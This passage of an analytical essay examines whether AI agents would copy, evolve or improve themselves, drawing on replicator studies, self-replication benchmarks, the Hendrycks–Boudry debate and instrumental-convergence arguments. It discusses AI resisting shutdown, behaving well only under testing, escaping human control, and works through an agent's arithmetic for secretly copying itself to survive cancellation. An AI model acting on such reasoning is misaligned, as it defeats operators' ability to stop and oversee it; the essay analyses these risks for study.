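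These results depend heavily on the programming language. In the adapted language, copying a byte takes only one instruction, so a copying loop can be very short. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tried SUBLEQ, a language whose single instruction subtracts one number from another and may then jump to another point in the program. Replicators are possible in SUBLEQ, but the shortest known ones are much longer, and none arose in the experiments. The findings show that replication can begin without intelligence or design when the components are favourable, but they don't give reason to expect that random code in general will start copying itself.

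### Counting the bits

Freitas and Merkle tried to quantify the difference between a replicator and a mind. The simplest software replicators they list take 16 to 808 bits, depending on the definition. Across mechanical, software and biological replicators, the descriptions range from about a hundred bits to a trillion. Their estimates for the human brain start at 1.6 billion bits for what a person can consciously recall. Counting one bit for each synapse gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ bits, and one calculation based on every nerve impulse in a lifetime reaches 10²⁰ bits.

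Freitas and Merkle also considered a much lower figure for the information an AI would need. The astronomer Carl Sagan had quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as saying that a million bits might be enough for a "true intellect". Minsky told them he didn't remember making exactly that claim and suggested a few hundred megabytes instead. But even a million bits is about 1,200 times their largest figure for the simplest replicators and 62,500 times their smallest. They concluded that artificial replicators were unlikely to contain an AI unless their designers made that a main aim.

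The comparison between a replicator's description and everything a mind has stored is not quite fair, because the description of something that can learn may be much shorter than what it eventually learns. By Freitas and Merkle's own figures, the human genome takes 6 billion bits at most, and perhaps fewer than 100 million if compressed, yet it is enough for a creature that both learns and reproduces. Still, the simplest replicators are much simpler than any known mind. Common computer viruses, for example, take only a few kilobytes.

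So there is no reason to expect a replicator to be intelligent. The bit counts don't settle whether to expect an intelligent machine to replicate, but if anything, they show how little a designer would have to add to make it do so. Kimi K3's weights take about 11 trillion bits, while a fifty-character copying command takes 400. The size of the weights does make copies harder to spread, since a worm can send a few kilobytes almost anywhere, while few machines could run Kimi K3.

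### Four hard cases

Intelligence and replication can be combined in four ways, and most familiar things are easy to place:

| | Replicates | Does not replicate |
|---|---|---|
| **Intelligent** | Horse, person with children | Mule, childless person, self-driving car |
| **Not intelligent** | Bacterium, computer worm | Stone, pocket calculator |

Some of these placements depend on what the labels mean. A mule almost never has offspring, but its cells divide all the time, so the answer depends on whether the system is the whole animal or a cell. The number of mules can also grow without any mule reproducing, because people keep breeding donkeys with horses. Likewise, a growing number of AI instances is no evidence that any of them copied itself.

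A person who has chosen not to have children may still be able to have them. The table puts this person in the right-hand column because it records what happens, but a table of abilities would put them in the left. The distinction between ability (what a system can do when told to) and tendency (what it does without being told) also applies to machines. Even parents don't fit the left-hand column exactly, because a child has two parents and is not a copy of either.

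The label "not intelligent" is debatable for the bacterium. Many bacteria find food by comparing a chemical's current concentration with its concentration a few seconds earlier, which requires only a brief memory. This is much simpler than learning a model of the world, but a broader definition of intelligence might include it.

It is doubtful that the self-driving car is intelligent or self-replicating. It predicts what other drivers will do, but if its makers freeze its memory before it leaves the factory, as Hawkins suggested, it can no longer learn. By his definition, the intelligence then belonged more to the system during training than to the car on the road. The factory builds the car's body and the company copies its software, so this is assisted copying. If the company gave the software permission to install itself in other cars, and it did so, the software would begin to replicate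 without becoming any more intelligent.

### How much outside help counts

Nothing replicates without help. A virus needs a cell, an AI model needs chips and electricity, and a bacterium needs food. Hawkins's strict test for his factory that builds factories makes sense only if it allows for natural surroundings. Von Neumann was more lenient, supplying his machine with all the components it needed and leaving the problem of energy for later. But he warned against choosing components that were too large, because a designer who starts with parts as capable as whole organisms has assumed what needs explaining.

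*Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication* (2022) proposes a measure called the "degree of self replication". It is highest when a system makes its replica from raw materials it gathers itself, and low when the system assembles the replica from complicated ready-made modules, especially ones containing microprocessors. Living things score high, while existing robotic replicators score low. AI systems now win mathematics medals, but self-replicating robots still depend on ready-made parts. This counts against Freitas and Merkle's forecast that versatile replicators would probably come long before AI.

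An AI model that copies itself into an existing data centre would also score very low, because people have already made the chips. But the measure reflects how much of the copying work the system does itself, and a low score doesn't guarantee safety. A computer worm makes no hardware and can still spread quickly. People can, however, switch off the hardware it depends on, as Brown and Duguid argued about replicators' surroundings.

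The kind of help matters as well as the amount. A cell's machinery follows whatever suitable instructions reach it, and so does a computer running a copy command. An engineer who starts a new instance could refuse. A chain letter spreads because people decide to copy it, so it depends on assisted copying even though its wording persuades them. With that distinction, self-replication can be graded by how much the system does for itself:

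| Grade | What the system does | What it depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Carries out none of the copying | People or their software do the copying | A company starts more instances of its model |
| 1 | Duplicates its own text or files | Someone else starts the copy | A self-printing program |
| 2 | Duplicates itself and starts the copy, which cannot repeat the process | A prepared machine | An agent starts a copy that lacks its access |
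| 3 | Makes working copies that can do the same in turn | Suitable machines already within reach | A replicator in the random-code experiment |
| 4 | Also finds and gains access to new machines or hosts | Machines or hosts that others made | A computer worm, a virus |
| 5 | Gathers raw materials and energy and makes its own parts | Natural surroundings | A bacterium, Hawkins's factory |

Full self-replication begins at grade 3, and Hawkins's strict test requires grade 5. An AI replicator would need to reach only grade 4 to be dangerous, or grade 3 in a data centre where it already had wide access.

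*SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for self-replication in language models, uses a different scale. It runs from level 0, copying a file within the same folder, to level 5, managing copies across many systems. Much of this scale concerns how far a copy travels. That matters for containment, but a file that reaches a remote machine and never runs there is still at grade 1 on the scale above.

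The grades also don't specify what the system copied. The basic copying task in *SOCK* requires an agent to duplicate "its own code or binary", and the test environment allows about a gigabyte of disk space by default. Some of the tested models were proprietary, with weights that stay on their owners' computers. An agent running on such a model could copy at most its harness, and the copy would still have to send requests to the same model. If the owner blocked those requests, both the original and the copy would stop working.

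A system has replicated itself only if the copy includes whatever gave the original its abilities. For an AI agent, that means the weights and a working harness, plus its notes and current task if the claim is about the agent and not just the model. If an agent running on a proprietary model downloaded an open-weight model and started it on another machine, it would have made a working system but not a copy of itself. If the new system then copied its own weights and harness to another machine, it would be the first to replicate itself.

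Requiring an exact match is too strict, because some parts of a system do nothing. Knierim and colleagues therefore test the 64-byte programs over several generations. They place a program beside random bytes and run it. They then move what it wrote into the program's place, put new random bytes beside it, and run it again, for a total of five runs. They repeat this five-run process nine times and count the byte positions that still agree in at least three of the results. A program counts as a self-replicator if at least 48 of its 64 byte positions meet this standard.

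Even this test can give a false positive. One program consisted almost entirely of two alternating bytes, with a four-byte copying routine near the front. Each generation wrote the routine two positions further along, but the pattern around it was so regular that 56 bytes still matched. After enough generations, the routine would have shifted past the end of the program and the copying would have stopped.

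## Whether AI systems would evolve by natural selection

In 1970 the geneticist Richard Lewontin set out what evolution by natural selection requires, and his conditions provide a test of Hawkins's claim that there is no evolution without self-replication. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, a philosophical paper on the evolution of AI, quote his three conditions, which amount to the following:

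- Variation: the members of a population differ from one another.
- Heredity: offspring tend to resemble their parents in the traits that affect reproduction.
- Different rates of reproduction: members with different traits leave different numbers of offspring.

These conditions mention reproduction but not who carries it out.

Small differences in reproduction can have large effects over many generations. If two variants of a program start with equal numbers and one leaves 10 per cent more copies per generation, it will outnumber the other by 2.6 to 1 after ten generations and by about 117 to 1 after fifty. With the same advantage, a variant that started as one program in a million would make up half the population after about 145 generations. Fifty human generations take more than a thousand years, but programs that copied themselves every hour would go through fifty in about two days.

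The advantage builds up only because copies take after their parents. If each copy came out as one variant or the other at random, the better copier would still leave more copies, but half of them would belong to its rival, and the two would be equal again in every generation. The Price equation, a general formula for how the average of a trait changes, separates these effects:

```
change in average trait = Cov(w, z) / W  +  E(w × d) / W
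```

Here z is the value of an individual's trait, w is the number of copies the individual leaves, W is the average of w, and d is the average difference in the trait between the individual's copies and the individual. The covariance, Cov(w, z), measures how much individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more copies, so the left-hand term gives the effect of selection. The right-hand term, where E means the average over the population, gives the effect of changes to the trait as it is passed on.

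In the example, let z be 1 for the better copier and 0 for its rival. With equal numbers of each, W is 1.05 and the covariance is 0.025, so selection raises the better copier's share from 50 to about 52.4 per cent in one generation. If each copy's type is random, the right-hand term exactly cancels the covariance term and the shares stay equal.

### When someone else does the copying

Navel oranges have no seeds, so the trees multiply only when growers graft cuttings onto other trees. Occasionally a branch mutates, and one such mutation produced the pink-fleshed Cara Cara orange, which growers then grafted widely. The oranges vary, the cuttings inherit the variation, and some varieties multiply far more than others, even though no navel orange tree has ever reproduced by itself.

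So Hawkins's claim is false as it stands. Evolution requires copying with inheritance, but someone else can do the copying. The essay *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* more defensibly claims that computers can't evolve to replace humans unless they learn to replicate without any human intervention and keep getting better at it. A population that relies on people for every copy can evolve, but it would struggle to replace humans.

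In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) produced this kind of evolution in language-model agents. Each run had 25 rounds, and in each round 20 agents answered the same arithmetic problem. The agents all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before its task. Every agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. One market fined agents 500 for each wrong answer, while the other charged them one unit for each token they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, the software picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had Claude rewrite that survivor's prompt "with variation" for a replacement. The agents had no memory and never learned how payment worked, so they couldn't plan for it.

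Over ten runs, average accuracy in the market with fines rose from 37 to 94 per cent. In the market that charged for tokens, the average answer shrank from 309 tokens to 160, and accuracy fell from 37 to 10 per cent. An agent that wrote 309 tokens a round went bankrupt in the fifth round, while one that wrote 160 lasted until the seventeenth. The model needed tokens to work through the problem, so selection for short answers also removed the working, even though nothing in that market penalised accuracy. The prompts that survived included phrases such as "You are a silent calculator".

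As a control, Pilgrim and colleagues replaced two randomly chosen agents in every round with rewritten copies of other randomly chosen agents. Accuracy still rose from 38 to 67 per cent. The rise was not statistically significant, but it suggests that Claude may tend to write more careful prompts even without selection, an effect that belongs in the right-hand term of the Price equation. The fall to 10 per cent is therefore more convincing evidence of selection, because it went against that tendency. The market was artificial, and real customers would soon drop a calculator that was wrong nine times out of ten, but they are less likely to notice a decline in work they can't easily check.

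Answering the same Edge question as Hillis, the psychologist Susan Blackmore (2015) made the much bolder argument that digital information is the replicator. People already copy it and keep building phones and servers to hold it, so in her view it can evolve even if no machine copies itself. "Evolution, not intelligent design, is sculpting the way they will think", she wrote of thinking machines. She suggested that people might end up like the mitochondrion, which was once a free-living cell and now supplies power to a larger one.

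Blackmore is right that natural selection can work whoever does the copying. But most of her evidence concerns quantity, such as the 100 hours of video that people were then uploading to YouTube every minute, and identical copies of a video do not evolve, however many there are. Boudry and Friederich also doubt that it helps to take the replicator's point of view when someone is deliberately choosing what to copy. Breeders' taste already explains a cocker spaniel's floppy ears, so there is little need to say that the dog's genes trick people into copying them by making it cute. On that view, Blackmore's account fits a catchy rumour better than a language model whose developers test it and then decide whether to release it.

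Paul Rainey and his co-author Hochberg argue that humans and AI could one day function as a single "evolutionary individual", through a merger like the one that produced mitochondria. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, which reports their argument in *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, calls the idea speculative. Selection could act on such combinations only if they reproduced as combinations, with children inheriting their parents' AI along with their genes.

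### Copying without evolution

Perfect copies can't evolve by selection, however many there are. Boudry and Friederich give most computer viruses as an example of reproduction without variation.

Copying errors are an unlikely source of variation in AI models. Cells make at most about one lasting error for every ten billion DNA letters they copy. At that rate, a copy of the AI model Kimi K3, which is 11 trillion bits, would contain about 1,100 errors. Software can catch such errors by comparing the checksums of the original and the copy, which are short numbers calculated from each file, and sending the data again if they don't match. An AI that copied its weights to a thousand machines would therefore normally produce identical copies.

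For such a population to evolve, something else would have to change the copies. Further training on one machine could alter the weights, and copies made from it afterward would inherit the change. An agent could also edit its instructions before passing them on. It could keep notes as it worked, such as a cheaper way to rent computers, but its descendants would inherit that discovery only if it copied the notes along with the weights.

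Animals don't genetically inherit what their parents learned. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's summary of a 2026 paper by three of the researchers in this debate, gives the inheritance of acquired traits as one reason AI could evolve faster than organisms. Another is that AI could improve by design instead of waiting for lucky mutations. Both would also make the change less like blind natural selection.

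### Family trees of existing models

Open-weight models already have lineages. Developers often fine-tune an existing model, training it further for a narrower purpose. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) describes a child model's weights as its parent's weights fine-tuned on new data. The child therefore inherits whatever the new training leaves unchanged.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public collection of models. One of them, IBM's Granite 3.1, had 146 descendants over five generations. Eighteen were made directly from the original. Thirteen of these were quantised versions, which store the weights less precisely to save memory, and five were fine-tuned. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tuned, were used to make further models.

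Laufer and colleagues compared the models' metadata, such as their licence, languages and intended task. Models in the same family resembled one another more than random pairs did. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent were, on average, more alike than a parent and its child.

Random mutation would normally have the opposite result. Each sibling would change in its own way, so two siblings would differ from each other by roughly the sum of their differences from the parent. Siblings can be closer to each other than to their parent if developers tend to make the same changes. For example, if two developers each turn a multilingual model into an English-only one, their models will share a trait that the parent lacks. The researchers found a drift towards English-only models, more permissive licences and shorter documentation. Developers may have caused much of this drift by altering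 the models in similar ways, even if English-only models left no more descendants than others.

Metadata is also only indirect evidence about the models themselves. Two models with the same licence may behave very differently, and a developer can copy a parent's description without checking that it is still accurate. The inheritance of weights is much better established, since fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights. It is less clear how far a model's traits determine how many descendants it has, because a famous publisher or an early release date could also attract developers. In all these families, people or software they set up did the copying.

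### Hendrycks's argument

Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects this kind of competition to produce dangerous AI. Hendrycks works at the Center for AI Safety, and his argument goes as follows:

1. There will be many AI agents, and they will differ because companies, armies and individuals want them for different purposes.
2. New agents will resemble earlier ones, because developers modify existing systems, reuse their training data and imitate their rivals.
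3. Some agents will spread more than others, for example because they are cheaper or more accurate.
4. Natural selection will therefore act on AI, and competition may make it a dominant force by weakening people's efforts to keep AI safe.
5. Natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour, and what makes animals altruistic or cooperative is unlikely to protect humans from AI.
6. The most influential AI agents will therefore probably be selfish, and people could lose control of their future.

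The premises about variation, resemblance and unequal spread are easy to accept, partly because they require so little. Hendrycks points out that successive versions only need to be similar, so even a model trained from scratch counts as a descendant if its developers reuse an earlier design. But he says that car designs, musical genres and legal systems also evolve in this sense. Lewontin's conditions imply that a population will change, but they don't determine which traits will spread.

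Hendrycks's prediction depends on the premise about selfishness. He calls behaviour selfish if it spreads the agent's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. For example, male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mothers ready to mate sooner. Genes for killing the cubs spread as a result, though the lions don't intend to spread them.

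In his main example for AI, one company tells its agent never to break the law, and a less responsible company tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can and can also break the law, so it will tend to earn more, and others will copy its design. This could certainly happen, since human firms face the same temptation, but it depends on how often the authorities catch offenders and how heavily they punish them. If the penalties are large enough, selection favours the law-abiding agent.

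Hendrycks also defines selfishness so broadly that it includes an AI that automates a task and puts people out of work, even if the AI has no concept of humans. Someone could agree that selection will favour selfish AI in this sense without expecting any AI to resist its operators or seize power.

The argument also does not show that AI systems will copy themselves. Selection favours self-copying only if it increases the number of copies that survive. As long as companies copy whatever sells, the models that spread will be the ones customers want, and a model that made unauthorised copies of itself might well lose its place on the market.

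### Breeding and domestication

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI can meet Lewontin's conditions, but they deny that selfishness follows. Dogs meet the conditions too, and people have bred many of them to be meek and obedient. A dog that attacks people often has no more puppies, because its owners have it killed or stop it from breeding. Other breeders have selected dogs for fighting, so the result depends on what the breeders want.

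Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. Boudry and Friederich argue that AI is still domesticated by that standard, because people decide which systems to develop, release and withdraw. They accuse Hendrycks of starting with Lewontin's broad definition of natural selection, which includes breeding, and then drawing conclusions that hold only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses. They add that domesticated AI could still be dangerous, since an army could breed systems to be as lethal as possible.

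Hendrycks had anticipated this objection in an appendix. He replied that people's choices are less free than they look, because a company that picks the most competitive AI is only responding to competition in the market. If one developer breeds selfishness out of its agents, another can sell a selfish version that performs better. People may also come to depend on an agent so much that they can't withdraw it. Finally, an agent that understands how people are testing it may behave well only during the test.

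Boudry and Friederich answer that an agent would hide its selfishness only if it were already selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. This is a good objection to the claim that evolution will produce selfish AI, but it is less reassuring about AI in general, because training could give a system a motive that selection then fails to remove.

The domestication argument also overstates how much it matters who controls reproduction. In Pilgrim and colleagues' market, the experimenters' rules decided which agents left copies, but charging for tokens still filled the market with agents that were nearly always wrong. Similarly, breeders who selected bulldogs for flat faces got dogs that struggle to breathe. People who control breeding can still get traits they didn't want if those traits come with the ones they selected and they don't notice or care. But neither the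 agents in that market nor the bulldogs began to seek power.

The evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels extended the dispute in April 2026 with the paper that the HUN-REN Centre summarised, which is about "evolvable AI", meaning AI that can undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish a breeder scenario, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises without human control. Boudry notes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that this distinction closely matches his own. But Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think that breeding AI is riskier than breeding animals. Selecting cows for milk doesn't make them harder to control, whereas developers select AI for intelligence, which is what lets humans control other animals.

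Boudry replies that chess programs have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. This is weak evidence about agents, because a chess program only chooses moves in a game, while an agent may write software and deal with people. However, the comparison with cows shows at most that selection for intelligence could give AI the ability to escape control, not that AI would also tend to do so.

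They also disagree about open-weight models. The three researchers think that having so many independent selectors makes the situation more like an ecosystem than a farm. Boudry points out that medieval crops and dogs also had thousands of independent breeders. He argues that the selectors' varied tastes make it less likely that all AI will end up with the same dangerous traits. His point holds for the population as a whole, but a single dangerous lineage could do harm even if most of the others were benign.

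In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) add that people can judge complex AI systems only by their outward behaviour, which makes rare disasters hard to rule out. Suppose a model fails catastrophically once in a million tasks. A developer who runs 10,000 tests has about a 99 per cent chance of seeing no such failure, but if the model then carries out 100 million tasks a day, about 100 of them will fail. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answers that dog breeders also judged only by outward traits for thousands of years. The comparison is limited, however, because breeders were not releasing millions of identical dogs at once.

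### Selection without people

All of them agree that AI would be more dangerous if it began to reproduce without human control. Boudry and Friederich compare this to domestic animals going feral. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) models an intermediate case in which AI programs design their own descendants but people decide which lineages receive computing resources. If programs could obtain those resources themselves, people would lose that control too.

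Attempts to remove feral AI could also make it harder to remove. Suppose a security program deletes 99 per cent of ordinary copies in every round, and one copy in 10,000 has an inherited trait that lets it escape. There will be as many resistant copies as ordinary ones after two rounds, and 100 times as many after three. Antibiotics select for resistant bacteria in the same way. But if no copies were resistant and they couldn't replace their losses quickly enough, the same program would wipe them out. Exact digital copying would make complete removal more likely, because a method that worked against one copy would often work against all of them.

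Boudry thinks the likely result is a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with well-behaved AI helping the defenders. He notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. This is reassuring about replicators that adapt by trial and error, but an intelligent agent might study the defences and plan its next version. Boudry and Friederich accept that feral AI might direct its own evolution. Its goals would then matter more than blind selection.

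How AI systems evolved would also depend on the traits they started with. A reader who commented on Boudry's essay observed that feral dogs still wag their tails because they descend from animals that people bred. AI that escaped might likewise start with much of the helpfulness its developers had selected for, and lose it only if less helpful variants left more copies.

Boudry and his opponents both support a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. To enforce rules before an escape, regulators would need some way to recognise AI that could evolve. Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that the distinction between breeders and ecosystems will be hard to apply until regulators can measure when a system has crossed from one to the other.

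If AI did start to reproduce on its own, selection would favour whatever made it copy itself more successfully. As in the example of the two programs, a 10 per cent advantage would be enough for one version to dominate within fifty generations. Evolution could therefore strengthen a tendency to self-replicate in systems that already had the ability. But this selection can begin only once some AI is copying itself, so it can't explain why the first AI would do so.

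## Whether an intelligent agent has reasons to copy or improve itself

The first AI to copy itself might do so because copying helps it achieve its goal. Omohundro (2008) begins *The Basic AI Drives* with a robot that only plays chess. He argues that unless its designers are very careful, the robot will resist being switched off, break into other machines to copy itself, and take resources without regard for anyone's safety. Nobody has to program these behaviours, because each can help the robot win. A robot that is off can't play, a copy can carry on if the original breaks, and a faster computer can look more moves ahead.

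Omohundro uses "drives" to mean tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted", not appetites like hunger. He expects sufficiently advanced AI of any design to have them, including a drive to improve itself. He argues that a system with a goal benefits from understanding how it works, because it can then look for changes that would make it better at reaching the goal.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the argument more general in *The superintelligent will* (2012), where he defends two claims. The first is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a brilliant machine might care only about chess or paperclips. The second, instrumental convergence, is that agents with different final goals are likely to share some intermediate goals. He expects these to be survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, thinking better, having better technology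 and having more resources.

An agent might copy itself to survive or to get more work done, but copying is not itself on Bostrom's list of intermediate goals, and there may be other ways to achieve the same ends. A robot at risk from power cuts, for example, could install a battery. The case for copying is therefore weaker than the case for survival, because it also depends on copying being better than the alternatives. The argument supports self-improvement more directly, because thinking better is one of the intermediate goals.

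Neither Omohundro nor Bostrom relies on human emotion, so they avoid the confusion that Hawkins found in people who expect machines to be ambitious. A route planner can avoid a closed bridge without feeling fear. But the argument requires a system with goals. A map has none, and a program that answers one question and stops has no further task that its survival would help complete. An AI agent with a long task has enough of a goal for the argument to apply, at least until the task ends.

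### When a copy is worth the risk

Suppose an agent has a task that takes 30 days, and each day there is a 1 per cent chance that something stops it for good. A single instance finishes only if it survives every day. If the agent starts two more instances at the beginning, and each runs its own risk independently, the task fails only if all three stop:

```
one instance:     0.99^30          = 0.74
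three instances:  1 - (1 - 0.74)^3 = 0.98
```

Running three instances instead of one raises the agent's chance of success from 74 to 98 per cent, which is a good reason to copy itself if copying has no drawbacks. But the agent's operators may object. If they notice the copies and stop every instance, the agent loses the 74 per cent chance it started with. Copying improves the agent's chance of success only if the probability of being stopped in this way is below about 25 per cent, because 0.75 × 0.98 is roughly 0.74.

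| Instances | Chance that at least one finishes | Chance of losing every instance that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | (no copying) |
| 2 | 93% | 21% |
| 3 | 98% | 25% |
| 4 | 99.5% | 26% |

Most of the benefit comes from the first copy. A fourth instance adds just over one percentage point, so an agent that wants copies only as insurance has little reason to make hundreds, especially if many copies are easier to notice than two.

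It is also generous to assume that copies fail independently. They run on the same weights and tend to make the same mistakes. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 18 of 30 agents running on the same model gave their branch of a shared program the same name. A bug that stops one instance may well stop the others. If half of the daily risk in the example comes from causes that stop all instances together, three instances succeed only 86 per cent of the time, and a 14 per cent chance of losing everything is enough to cancel the gain.

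The agent may also have an easier option than copying itself. If it saves its notes every evening and someone restarts it after a crash, it loses at most a day's work and hardly needs a copy. It might also be able to ask its operators for a second machine. The agent has the strongest reason to copy itself secretly when its task is long, nobody will restart it, and it expects the operators to refuse.

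The agent's reasons depend on what the 1 per cent represents. If it is the risk of a power cut, the operators would probably be glad of a spare. If it is the chance that the operators change their minds, an agent that wants to do what they want has no reason to carry on after they cancel, while one that wants the task finished regardless does. The arithmetic is the same for both agents, and only their goals differ.

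An agent might also copy itself to get more done. Whether this helps depends on how well the work divides and whether there is enough hardware to run every copy. Anthropic had teams of agents build a text-based fantasy game and varied the size of the team. As the number of agents rose from 10 to 80, a smaller fraction of their proposed changes made it into the shared program, with a steep drop for the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Newer models did better, in some cases by rarely touching one another's files. For work with many connected parts, an agent might therefore do better with one faster instance than with eighty at the original speed.

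### Does a machine need a survival instinct?

In Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun reject the idea that machines will fight to survive. They argue, much as Hawkins does, that people confuse intelligence with the drive for dominance. They also argue that AI never needed a survival instinct because it never went through natural selection. They point out that female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and cooperate closely without clear hierarchies, whereas males fight over mates, and they suggest that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

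This argument doesn't answer Omohundro, who never assumed an instinct, though it is a good reply to anyone who thinks intelligence brings a lust for power. Omohundro's argument requires a system that pursues a goal, and Zador and LeCun define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills "in pursuit of a goal". The computer scientist Stuart Russell made this point in an online exchange with LeCun in 2019. A robot that has to fetch coffee can't do so once it is switched off, so it has a reason to prevent that even if it places no value on survival.

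LeCun answered that subgoals of this kind are much weaker than built-in objectives. People's behaviour gives him some support, because a reason to take something is only one of several considerations they weigh. Almost everyone could use more money, whatever they want from life, but few people rob banks. Most have other aims that robbery would damage and expect to get caught, and many would refuse even if they were sure of getting away with it.

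LeCun is right that this reason may not decide what a system does, though Russell is right that it exists. The only goal of Russell's robot is to fetch coffee, so it has no competing goal to stop it from disabling the person at the switch. Developers train current AI models to respect many limits, but it is unclear how well the models do so when a limit gets in the way of a task. Zador and LeCun's assurance that intelligence can serve "whatever goals we set for it" also assumes that people can set those goals reliably.

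Their examples are about dominance, which is different from copying. An agent could start a spare instance of itself without dominating anyone.

### What the theorems prove

Alexander Turner and colleagues expressed part of the argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They consider an agent that moves between possible states of the world and receives some reward in each. They prove that in environments with certain symmetries, most ways of assigning the rewards make it best for the agent to keep a wide range of options open. Many environments in which someone can shut the agent down have these symmetries.

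In a simplified case, an agent must choose between switching off, which leads to one permanent outcome, and staying on, which lets it choose among three others. Four different rewards can be assigned to these four outcomes in 24 ways, and the "off" outcome gets the highest reward in six of them. In the other 18, the agent does best by staying on. If staying on led to 99 outcomes instead of three, it would be best in 99 per cent of the possible assignments.

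"Most" therefore means most of the possible reward assignments, with every rearrangement counted equally. But developers choose rewards deliberately. They could train an agent to shut down on request, which would give a high reward to an outcome that few of the counted assignments favor. The theorem also describes agents that act optimally for their reward, and training may produce systems that don't.

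Turner and colleagues proved nothing specifically about copying. A second instance does keep some options open, because the agent can still run after one machine is switched off. But if unauthorised copying makes the operators shut everything down, it closes options, and the theorem gives no general reason to expect it. Whether copying counts as gaining power depends on the details of the environment, as in the 30-day example.

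In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and supposes that nobody knows anything about what she ultimately wants. He uses decision theory to work out which choices she is more likely to make if she is rational and her desires are random. He finds that she leans towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve her present desires, or give her more choices later. He finds no general bias towards self-preservation, self-improvement or gathering resources, and he concludes that the biases he does find support Bostrom's fears only weakly.

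Gallow argues that Sia, a hypothetical intelligent agent, would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance. This bias supports making a spare instance if it protects against crashes, but counts against making a secret copy that might provoke a shutdown. Sia would also be biased towards keeping her desires, which gives her a reason to be cautious about changing herself.

A defender of Bostrom can reply that nobody builds agents with random desires. Companies build them to finish tasks, and for most tasks it helps to be running, well equipped and competent. That seems correct, but the argument then rests on what people will want from AI and how training shapes the agents, rather than on what almost any possible mind would do.

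David Thorstad, another philosopher, argues in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024) that the leading theorems of this kind face five challenges and don't establish that AI is likely to disempower humanity. The mathematics certainly falls far short of that conclusion. In the simplified case above, an agent that merely declines to switch itself off counts as having kept more options, even though it has taken nothing from anyone. Likewise, an agent can copy itself by starting a second instance on a machine its operators gave it, which is very different from breaking into a stranger's computer.

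### Why an AI might not want a better successor

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, uses Bostrom's reasoning to argue against the expectation that AI will improve itself. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), he observes that people fear more capable AI because it might not share their goals. An AI that built something more capable than itself would face the same danger. If it understood the problem and had no solution, it would have reason not to build such a system.

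Omohundro and Bostrom expect agents both to improve themselves and to protect their goals, but these aims can conflict. Suppose an AI has a 60 per cent chance of achieving its goal as it is. A better successor would have a 90 per cent chance if it shared the goal, and none if it didn't. Building the successor is worthwhile only if the AI is more than two-thirds sure that the successor will share its goal, since two-thirds of 90 is 60. The risk is hardly ever worth taking if the AI is already almost certain to achieve its goal.

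Salib's argument holds much better for some kinds of improvement than for others. Training a new model, or retraining an old one, can change the model's behavior in ways that nobody predicts. Writing a better search tool or keeping better notes doesn't change the weights, so it poses much less danger to the agent's goals. An agent might therefore refuse to alter its weights but readily improve things like its tools and notes. In Anthropic's tests, 45 agents were given the shared task of finding security flaws in software. They built tools for themselves and learned to specialise in particular kinds of flaw.

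The argument is also weaker if the AI finds a reliable way to pass on its goals, which might be easier for a system that can inspect and test its successor at length. It may not apply to an AI that cares only about its current task, since that AI wouldn't care what its successor wants later. An AI that expects a rival to overtake it might accept a risky improvement anyway, much as companies and governments do. A system that simply does what its developers ask will help build its successor if they ask for one.

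Exact copying largely avoids Salib's problem, because the copy has the same weights and so the same trained tendencies. An AI trying to preserve its goals therefore has a reason to prefer copying itself to improving itself. Bostrom noted that software agents can make exact duplicates of themselves, so they have less reason than people to care whether any particular body survives, as long as a copy keeps the goal.

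For a language-model agent, much of the goal is in its instructions rather than its weights. A copy of the weights without the instructions might help with the original task, do nothing, or follow the instructions of whoever prompts it next. Even a perfect copy could become a rival if the goal refers to the agent itself. For example, two identical instances have different goals if each aims to get the highest score for itself.

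### Tests of copying without an order

Researchers have often told models to copy themselves. Evidence about whether models tend to do so on their own has to come from situations where nobody tells them to, and even those situations may contain hints to copy.

*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of 21 models in settings that imitate real computing services. In one task, an agent has to keep a service running smoothly as demand rises and falls. This normally involves starting additional copies, so Zhang and colleagues measured how often agents made more copies than the task needed, and how many more. Other settings put the agent under pressure, for example by threatening to terminate it. On a combined measure of risk, more than half of the models scored above 0.5, which Zhang and colleagues treat as the safety threshold.

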